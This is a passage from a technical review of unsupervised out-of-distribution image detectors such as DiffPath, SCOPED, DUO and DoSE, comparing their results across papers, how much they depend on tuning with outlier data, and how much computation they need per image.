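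- **Bomatter and colleagues.** Their 95% intervals cover only the choice of test images. The interval for DoSE on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN runs from 0.796 to 0.808, and every other published value lies outside it.
- **Javid and colleagues.** They ran DUO with five random seeds and found an average AUROC of 0.897 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The deviation was largest with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, at 0.017. The denoisers stayed fixed, so the seeds cover random choices such as the added noise and the directions of the small shifts, but not retraining. The baselines have no such figures.

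None of these figures covers what happens when another group prepares the images, trains the backbone and writes the code. For six detectors, we can estimate this from the nine dataset pairs that appear in both of the large comparisons. The averages below are recalculated from the individual pairs:

| Detector | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE | 0.928 | 0.726 | −20 |
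| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 | −10 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 | −5 |
| Typicality | 0.832 | 0.751 | −8 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 | +14 |
| WAIC | 0.601 | 0.729 | +13 |

Javid and colleagues claim that DUO scores 0.897 against EigenScore's 0.838, a gain of about 6 points. This is more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds, so the choice of seed cannot explain it. But the scores of five of the six detectors in the table differ by more than 6 points between the two comparisons. Some rise and others fall, so comparing detectors within a single paper does not cancel out the changes. DoSE goes from first to last of the six, and DDPM-OOD from fifth to first.

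DUO's gain over EigenScore is more credible than these shifts might suggest, because Shoushtari co-wrote both papers and presumably knew how to run EigenScore. The two papers report similar EigenScore results on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, 0.825 and 0.810. However, DUO's lead shrinks to about 3 points against the average in the EigenScore paper, which came from partly tuned settings. DUO's 20-point lead over DoSE in the same benchmark is much less secure, because it depends on a Glow baseline that scored far below its inventors' results for unknown reasons.

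## How much do the results depend on tuning with outlier data?

Every detector has settings, such as a noise level, a layer or a file compressor, that researchers must choose before they see any test images. If they choose the settings that give the best AUROC on the test outliers, the published result will be too high.

Part of the excess is chance. If ten settings each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.01, the highest of the ten measurements will be about 0.815 on average. A larger test set reduces the standard error and therefore this part of the excess.

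Most of the excess remains no matter how many images there are. The best setting may be different for house numbers than for faces. A researcher who knows which outliers to expect can change the setting to match, but a detector in use has to keep one setting for all inputs.

### Four ways to choose a setting

Researchers who tune on the test outliers can choose a separate setting for each test pair or one setting that does well on all pairs. A single setting leaves less room to inflate the results, because it has to work on digits, faces and photographs.

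Tuning on a different outlier set keeps the test outliers from influencing the choice of settings. The result is a fair estimate of performance on new outliers that resemble the test set, but the method still breaks the rule that an unsupervised detector uses only in-distribution (ID) data.

Some researchers instead alter ID images, such as by turning photographs upside down, and pick the setting that best separates them from the originals. They don't need a second dataset, but they have to guess how outliers will differ from ID images.

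Tuning with only unaltered ID data is the strictest way to avoid using outliers. The builder can measure how much a score varies on familiar images, but not whether it rises on unfamiliar ones. Someone who tries several ID-only rules and keeps the one with the best benchmark results has still used the outliers, and readers couldn't tell from the published method.

### SCOPED with and without hindsight

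Barkley and colleagues measured how much their detector, SCOPED, gains from choosing its noise level using test results. SCOPED is based on the ratio between the size of the score and the curvature of the log density. To choose the default noise levels, they calculated how much of the signal in CIFAR-10 images survives at each diffusion step. They picked step 1, where the image is almost intact, and step 300, where about 95% of the signal remains. The default detector takes the larger of the two steps' outlier scores. A simpler version uses only step 300, and a best-case version uses whichever single step gives the highest AUROC on each test pair.

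| ID data and outliers | Default, steps 1 and 300 | Step 300 alone | Best single step for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.940 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.768 |
| SVHN, average of three pairs | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| CelebA, average of three pairs | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| **All nine pairs** | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.944 |

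Choosing the noise level in hindsight scores 5 points higher than the default and 6 points higher than the version with one fixed step. The second comparison is closer because both versions use a single noise level. The gain is enough to change the ranking on these nine pairs, since the default's 0.892 is below DiffPath's 0.918, while the hindsight score of 0.944 would be above the 0.928 of DoSE and MSMA.

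More than 90% of the gain over step 300 comes from two pairs, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the default ranks slightly worse than chance, while the best case looks like a fairly capable detector of new classes.

No single-step detector could achieve all three of the best-case values for CIFAR-10. Step 200 is best for SVHN outliers but gives an AUROC of only 0.280 on CelebA outliers, while step 1 is best for CelebA but gives 0.667 on SVHN. The near-shift result is also sensitive to the step, falling from 0.768 at step 1 to 0.557 at step 3.

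The default may have benefited from some luck. Step 300 has the highest average of the ten steps that Barkley and colleagues tested, and steps 200 and 400 average 0.850 and 0.868. The default also ranked second among the 25 combinations of an early and a middle step that they tried, well above the mean of 0.842. They say they used only ID data, and a sensible guess could have led to the same steps. But the signal falls smoothly with the noise level, so the curve gives no strong reason to prefer step 300 to its neighbours. When Javid and colleagues ran SCOPED, it averaged 0.803 on the same nine pairs, though a different network or implementation could also explain the drop.

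One part of SCOPED depends on outlier results. Barkley and colleagues multiply each ratio by +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the sum of the score's entries. This factor adds separate information about the image. They describe it as resolving a sign ambiguity, but the ratio's numerator and denominator already have definite values. Their evidence for including the factor is that the mean AUROC over the 25 combinations is 0.842 with it and 0.810 without it.

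At the default steps, the factor raises SCOPED's result on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 from 0.602 to 0.924 but lowers it on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to 0.468. Without the factor, SCOPED would perform about as well as EigenScore and DUO on that near shift. A builder with only CIFAR-10 images can't tell whether to include the factor.

### Did DiffPath's inventors tune on the test outliers?

Barkley and colleagues contrast their procedure with DiffPath, whose inventors, they write, "sweep hyperparameters on OOD benchmarks". Heng and colleagues did compare several versions of DiffPath on the same twelve pairs that make up their main results. They varied the dataset used to train the single network, and they compared the six-number summary of the diffusion path with a version that uses curvature alone. The averages were:

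| Network trained on | Six statistics | Curvature alone |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.931 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.853 | |
| ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.806 |
| SVHN | 0.838 | |

The headline result of 0.931 is the highest in the table. Curvature alone cannot tell an image from its colour negative, which gave Heng and colleagues a reason, independent of the benchmark, to use six statistics. They recommend the six because combining several statistics is more robust, but curvature alone sometimes scores higher on individual pairs. With the ImageNet network, for example, it scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while the six statistics scored 0.856.

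They justify the CelebA network with the test results. They observe that it performs best overall, mainly on pairs that include CelebA, and conclude that DiffPath benefits when the network has seen images from the datasets in the test. They also tried between 5 and 50 steps along the path and used 10, which had the highest average, but this choice changed the average by at most about 2 points. For the mixture model that turns the six statistics into an outlier score, they tried different numbers of components and covariance shapes, but they do not say which data they used to choose between them.

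The charge is therefore a fair description of the experiments, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. Heng and colleagues published the alternatives, put the ImageNet result of 0.850 beside the CelebA result in their main table, and kept each version fixed across all twelve pairs. Picking the better statistic and the better of these two networks for every pair would raise the average only from 0.931 to 0.940. The choice of network matters much more, accounting for 8 points.

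Even without a sweep, using the CelebA network on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA breaks the unsupervised rule, because the network was trained on the dataset that supplies the outliers. DiffPath scores 0.897 on this pair with the CelebA network and between 0.482 and 0.502 with the other three networks. Barkley and colleagues chose the same network for SCOPED, partly because it had done well in earlier detection work, so SCOPED's score of 0.940 on this pair is open to the same objection.

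A simple alternative is to train the network on whichever dataset is ID, which requires no outliers. Based on the published results, DiffPath would then average 0.905. CIFAR-10 vs CelebA would fall to 0.484, but the other eleven pairs would average 0.943, slightly more than the 0.934 they reach with the CelebA network. This approach would require a separate network for each ID dataset, which DiffPath was designed to avoid.

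### Noise levels, distances and compressors

Graham and colleagues designed DDPM-OOD to avoid having to choose a noise level. When they reconstructed from a single level, the better choice depended on the dataset pair. Raising the noise from step 250 to step 500, out of 1,000, improved the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.378 to 0.510 but lowered it on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.904 to 0.748. DDPM-OOD instead averages across 100 evenly spaced levels. Leaving out the noisiest levels improved the AUROC slightly on some pairs but lowered it much more on others. With nothing above step 200, it fell from 0.685 to 0.456 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. No shortened range beat the full one on average.

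Graham and colleagues did compare two other choices on the test outliers. One was how to combine the distances into an outlier score. Averaging the standardised distances gave a mean AUROC of 0.795 over their fifteen pairs, while a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine both gave 0.756. They suggest that the more flexible methods overfitted to noisy distances.

The choice of distance had a far larger effect on some pairs. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, squared error alone scored 0.402, the perceptual distance alone 0.985, and the two together 0.979. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, squared error scored higher, at 0.703 compared with 0.505 for the perceptual distance. Using both is a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know which outliers to expect.

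These results also suggest an explanation for the low DDPM-OOD scores that Heng and colleagues measured:

| Test pair | Squared error alone, Graham and colleagues | Both distances, Graham and colleagues | Rerun by Heng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.979 | 0.390 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.990 | 0.795 |

On all three pairs, the rerun's results are much closer to those from squared error alone. Perhaps the rerun left out the perceptual distance or the distance had little effect, though this is only an inference from the numbers.

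Users of LMD, the inpainting detector, must also choose a mask and a distance measure, and the best choice of either is not obvious before the outliers are known.

The corrected baselines also depend on tuning. Ren and colleagues set the corruption rate for their likelihood ratio using outlier data separate from the test outliers. Goodier and Campbell's ratio for diffusion models needs a cut-off between low and high noise levels, and the best cut-off depends on which details the outliers share with the in-distribution data.

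Input complexity has no numerical setting, but its results depend heavily on the compressor. Serrà and colleagues published results for several compressors, which show how much the results vary. A compressor could also be chosen without outlier data by taking the one that produces the smallest files on ID images. That rule would be defensible, though small files on ID images don't guarantee good outlier detection.

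### Are rotated and flipped images a neutral substitute?

Javid and colleagues use only ID calibration images to choose the layer at which DUO measures sensitivity. They rotate the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flip them from top to bottom, then keep the layer that separates the altered images from the originals with the highest average AUROC.

Tuning with altered images still assumes that outliers differ mainly in arrangement. Rotating a photograph changes the arrangement of its contents but keeps its colours, contrast and most of its texture. The procedure therefore favours layers that respond to arrangement, which is useful for finding new classes but gives little information about detecting blur, fog or plain backgrounds.

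How unusual the altered images are also depends on the ID data. An upside-down face is unusual, but an upside-down 6 is a 9, and a 0 or an 8 hardly changes, so some of the supposed outliers made from SVHN are ordinary digits. Microscope images often have no right way up, so rotating them might produce nothing unusual.

Graham and colleagues used flipped images as test outliers, so their results can be used to check how well performance on flips predicts performance on other datasets. DDPM-OOD separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN digits with an AUROC of 0.979, but from the same photographs flipped top to bottom with only 0.632. Top-to-bottom flips of CelebA faces were much easier to detect, at 0.933. Mirroring from left to right gave about 0.50 on both datasets, which is unsurprising because a mirrored horse or face looks normal. Javid and colleagues sensibly leave this transformation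 out.

Using flipped images to choose the distance for DDPM-OOD would have given mixed results. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, top-to-bottom flips gave 0.572 for squared error and 0.586 for the perceptual distance, which slightly favours the perceptual distance. The differences on real outliers were much larger, with the perceptual distance better by 58 points on SVHN but worse by 20 on CelebA.

DUO's procedure may still pick good layers. Javid and colleagues report that layers in the middle of the decoder, the second half of the network, detect outliers better than early layers or the output, and that the procedure reliably picks from this region. The altered images only have to identify a good region, not predict the final AUROC.

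They choose the noise levels for the sensitivity measurement without using any altered images. They keep the three levels at which the measurement varies least across ID images, relative to its average. Because a stable measurement may be uninformative, they consider only low and intermediate noise levels, where uncertainty still differs between inputs.

The weight $\gamma$ on reconstruction error is harder to choose. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the amounts by which the standardised reconstruction error and sensitivity rise on outliers, and let $\rho$ be their correlation on ID images. Javid and colleagues show that the best weight, when both measurements deserve some, is

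$$\gamma^*=\frac{\Delta_R-\rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R+\Delta_J)}.$$

"Best" here means the weight that moves the average outlier furthest from the average ID image, relative to the spread of ID scores. Suppose $\rho=-0.5$ and sensitivity rises by 2 standard deviations on the outliers. If reconstruction error rises by 1 standard deviation, the best weight is 0.44. If it falls by 0.5, as it might on easy outliers, the best weight is 0.22.

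ID images can be used to estimate $\rho$ but not the two shifts. Javid and colleagues calculate one weight per ID dataset from calibration images alone, so they must assume something about how outliers behave. This avoids tuning on the test outliers, but the weight can't be the best one for every kind of outlier.

### Both groups by the same standard

The next table compares the choices behind both groups of detectors. The last column gives the range of AUROCs across the options researchers tried, which indicates how much a choice could inflate a result. The ranges are only a rough guide because they cover different pairs and different numbers of options.

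| Detector | Choice | Data used to make or compare it | AUROCs across the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input complexity | PNG or FLIF | Results published for both | 0.787 to 0.950 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
| DoSE | Kernel estimates or support vector machine | Results published for both | 0.861 to 0.949 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 |
| DDPM-OOD | How to combine the distances | Test outliers | 0.756 to 0.795, fifteen pairs |
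| DiffPath | Training set of the network | Test outliers | 0.838 to 0.931, twelve pairs |
| SCOPED | Two noise levels | ID images | 0.776 to 0.897, nine pairs |
| DUO | Number and size of the small shifts, number of noise draws | Fixed in advance | 0.892 to 0.901, twelve pairs |

The single-image typicality test is omitted here because it has almost nothing to tune once the flow is trained. DoSE's statistics were meant to be chosen from ID data alone. DUO has the most careful tuning procedure of the diffusion detectors, and its minor settings hardly affect the results. EigenScore's dependence on tuning is less clear because its main published results include some tuning on a validation set.

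Graham and colleagues' experiments compare an older detector, DoSE, with a newer one, DDPM-OOD, under nearly equal conditions. They trained their own Glow models and ran DoSE with the default settings of a standard software library. DoSE scored 0.964 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, in line with its inventors' results, so it does not need special tuning to do well on that pair. Over the six ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, DoSE averaged 0.890 and DDPM-OOD averaged 0.940.

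That 5-point lead comes partly from picking the best way to combine the distances. With the support vector machine, which DoSE also used, DDPM-OOD would have averaged 0.913 and led by about 2 points. Most of that drop comes from CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where DDPM-OOD scored 0.685 with the simple average and 0.568 with the support vector machine, compared with 0.546 for DoSE.

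## What does each detector cost to run?

DDPM-OOD performed slightly better than DoSE, but it ran its network hundreds of times per image, while DoSE ran Glow once. Papers report this as the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the network runs to score one input. NFE is the same on any hardware, but it doesn't account for the size of the network or how many of the runs can happen in parallel.

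### Evaluations per image

Glow computes the latent vector and the volume term in one pass, so raw likelihood, typicality and DoSE each need one evaluation. Input complexity needs one evaluation and a run of a file compressor. The likelihood ratio needs two evaluations because the background model also has to score the image, and WAIC with five models needs five.

PixelCNN can also score an image in one evaluation, although it generates images one value at a time. Suppose an image consisted of three values, 7, 2 and 9. Its likelihood would be $p(7)\,p(2\mid 7)\,p(9\mid 7,2)$. In a finished image all three values already exist, so the network can compute the three factors together. The weights that would let a factor depend on later values are set to zero. To generate the same image, the network has to produce the 7 before it can compute the probabilities for the second value. Generating a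 CIFAR-sized image this way takes up to 3,072 passes, one after another.

A diffusion model's full likelihood bound has a term for each noise level, and Heng and colleagues count 1,000 model evaluations for it. These evaluations don't depend on one another, because one can add any amount of noise directly to the clean image.

The number of network evaluations in a continuous flow isn't fixed. Bomatter and colleagues use the Dormand–Prince solver, which adjusts its step length as it goes. At each step it computes two estimates of different accuracy, and if they differ too much, it tries again with a shorter step. Each step takes six new evaluations. For example, if an image needed 20 steps, it would take about 120 evaluations, all in sequence. Computing a likelihood also requires the change in volume along the way, which involves derivatives of the network. SITN avoids this extra work because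 it tests only the final noise vector. Its two statistics take almost no time to compute, but it still has to solve the flow's equation for every image.

Adding the local intrinsic dimension to a flow's likelihood requires the full matrix of derivatives. Bomatter and colleagues consider computing this matrix practical for Glow but far too computationally demanding for flow matching.

Among the diffusion detectors, DUO's count is easy to derive. It shifts the noisy image back and forth in 32 directions at three noise levels, and it measures reconstruction error once at each of five levels:

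$$3\times 32\times 2+5=197.$$

EigenScore also needs two evaluations per direction, but it repeats them for every noise level, every draw of noise and every round of adjusting the directions. These factors multiply, so the total reaches 7,000 evaluations. SCOPED needs two evaluations and two products of the network's derivative matrix with a random vector. Barkley and colleagues count each product as roughly one evaluation, so the total is about four, or two for the version with a single noise level.

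| Detector | Evaluations per image | Can they run at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, typicality or DoSE with Glow; likelihood with PixelCNN | 1 | |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | yes |
| SCOPED | about 4 | yes |
| WAIC, five models | 5 | yes |
| MSMA | 10 | yes |
| DiffPath | 10 | no |
| DUO | 197 | yes |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | partly |
| Diffusion likelihood bound | 1,000 | yes |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | partly |
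| LMD | 10,000 | partly |
| Continuous flow | varies | no |

The 350 evaluations listed for DDPM-OOD may be too few for the original method. Graham and colleagues reconstructed each image from a hundred noise levels, so 350 evaluations would allow only 3.5 per reconstruction. The groups that list this number probably used fewer levels.

### Seconds per image

Javid and colleagues timed six diffusion detectors on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), processing one image at a time. They included GEPC, which checks whether the network responds consistently to transformed copies of an image, along with detectors already described. The last two columns are calculated from their measurements.

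| Detector | Evaluations | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per evaluation | One million images, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 19.1 | 6.0 years |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 1.4 | 110 days |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10.3 | 42 days |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 29.0 | 3.4 days |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 3.2 days |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 9.4 | 1.7 days |

DUO runs its network 197 times per image and DiffPath runs its network ten times, but both take the same time. DiffPath has to run its evaluations in sequence because each step starts where the previous one ended. DUO can prepare all its shifted images in advance and send them through the network together. This takes little longer than processing one image, because a single 32-by-32-pixel image leaves most of a GPU idle. DUO would need 5.7 seconds per image if it had to run its evaluations in sequence at DiffPath's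 pace.

EigenScore benefits in the same way. It uses 20 times as many evaluations as DDPM-OOD but takes only 2.6 times as long. MSMA's ten evaluations are also independent of one another, so it should be faster than DiffPath on the same network, but the timings don't include MSMA or SCOPED. Barkley and colleagues' claim that SCOPED takes much less time than detectors that follow a path is plausible, but their main comparison lists evaluations, not seconds.

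Running evaluations in parallel takes memory, and larger images need more of it. For 256-by-256-pixel portraits, Javid and colleagues had to reduce the number of directions from 32 to 8. That lowers the number of evaluations to 53, but each one processes 64 times as many pixels as before.

DUO, the fastest of these detectors, takes 0.28 seconds per image. At fewer than four images per second, it could not inspect every frame of ordinary video on one such GPU. A classifier usually needs only one pass per image, so the detector in front of it would account for most of the system's computation.

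### What would batching change?

The million-image figures are based on the GPU finishing one image before it starts the next. Someone with a large archive would process many images together. DiffPath could then take the first step for hundreds of images at once, then the second step, and so on. LMD and DDPM-OOD could also process images in batches to use the GPU's full capacity.

Once the GPU is full, running time depends on the total amount of calculation, so the number of evaluations is again a good guide to it. As a rough estimate, suppose batching brought every detector down to the 1.4 milliseconds per evaluation that DUO and EigenScore already reach. DiffPath would then need about four hours for a million images, and LMD about five months. DUO would still need about three days, because it already runs its evaluations in parallel. Larger batches might speed up all three further, but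 with networks of the same size, DiffPath would still be roughly twenty times faster than DUO. The equal times for DiffPath and DUO therefore apply to a system that has to judge each image as it arrives.

The timing table contains no flow or autoregressive detectors, and Heng and colleagues leave the evaluation counts blank for the flow-based detectors in their comparison, so neither source shows how many seconds a corrected baseline would save. With one to five evaluations, these baselines should be among the fastest detectors, but a pass through Glow doesn't take the same amount of computation as a pass through a diffusion network. If a Glow pass took 29 milliseconds, as long as one DiffPath step, DoSE could score a million images one at a time in about eight hours.

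### Does more computation buy accuracy?

Across detectors, there is no clear relationship between computation and average AUROC. MSMA had a higher average AUROC than LMD with a thousandth of the evaluations, and DUO had a higher average than EigenScore with less than 3% of them. Because these detectors measure different things, experiments that vary the computation within one detector are more informative.

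Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath with four different numbers of steps, each of which takes one evaluation:

| Steps | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CelebA | Average of twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.979 | 0.931 |
| 25 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.997 | 0.919 |
| 50 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.996 | 0.910 |

Five steps were almost as good as the usual ten, and fifty were worse than either. More steps helped on SVHN vs CelebA and hurt on the other two pairs shown. A finer path should estimate the curvature more accurately, but the average suggests that the coarse estimate detects novelty at least as well.

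Heng and colleagues also left out part of the exact derivative along the path. Including it would have roughly doubled the computation and required much more memory, and they did not test whether it would improve detection.

For DUO, Javid and colleagues varied several settings that affect the cost. The evaluation counts below follow from the same formula as the 197:

| Version of DUO | Evaluations | Average AUROC, twelve pairs |
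|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error only | 5 | 0.704 |
| Sensitivity at one noise level | 69 | 0.890 |
| 24 directions | 149 | 0.892 |
| Default | 197 | 0.897 |
| 48 directions | 293 | 0.901 |
| Three draws of noise for sensitivity | 581 | 0.898 |

Going from 5 to 69 evaluations adds almost 19 points, because the extra evaluations measure something new. Beyond 69 evaluations, more than eight times as much computation adds at most about 1 point. Even this gain is uncertain, since the average also varies between random seeds. More than half of the improvement from 24 to 48 directions comes from a single pair, CIFAR-100 vs CelebA.

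The same pattern holds for the near shift, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the version with 69 evaluations scores 0.879 and EigenScore scores 0.880 with about a hundred times as many. So detecting new classes does not seem to require that many evaluations. Using one noise level instead of two halves SCOPED's compute and lowers its average by less than 1 point.

### Training and calibration

The compute per image doesn't include training. DoSE, typicality, MSMA, DDPM-OOD, LMD, EigenScore and DUO each need one trained network for each ID dataset, while the likelihood ratio needs two and WAIC needs five. The likelihood ratio could need more, because each corruption rate tested requires its own background model.

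DiffPath and SCOPED need only one network for all ten datasets, and it can be a pretrained one. This saves the most training when the ID data change often. But Heng and colleagues warn that networks trained on ordinary photographs may not suit specialised images such as medical scans, so a hospital might have to train its own.

DUO needs a diffusion model of the ID data, so it is "training-free", as Javid and colleagues call it, only if such a model already exists. They list this requirement as a limitation when data are scarce or training is expensive.

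Calibration also takes time. DiffPath must compute path statistics for the ID training images before it can test new images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes 500,000 evaluations, or about four hours when processing one image at a time.

DUO uses only 500 calibration images but does more computation on each. To choose a layer, it measures sensitivity on the original image and four rotated or flipped copies, at five noise levels. Each measurement takes 64 evaluations, for a total of 800,000, assuming that one run records all the candidate layers. At 1.4 milliseconds each, the evaluations would take about 19 minutes.

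EigenScore could take much longer. Shoushtari and colleagues calculate its means and standard deviations from training images, and at 9.48 seconds per image, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take five and a half days. A few hundred images should be enough to estimate these statistics, which would shorten the process considerably. Tuning on validation data adds more runs.

Calibration is done once for each ID dataset, so it matters mainly for small jobs. DUO's 800,000 calibration evaluations would add less than half a percent to the 197 million it needs to score a million images, but scoring a thousand images takes only 197,000.
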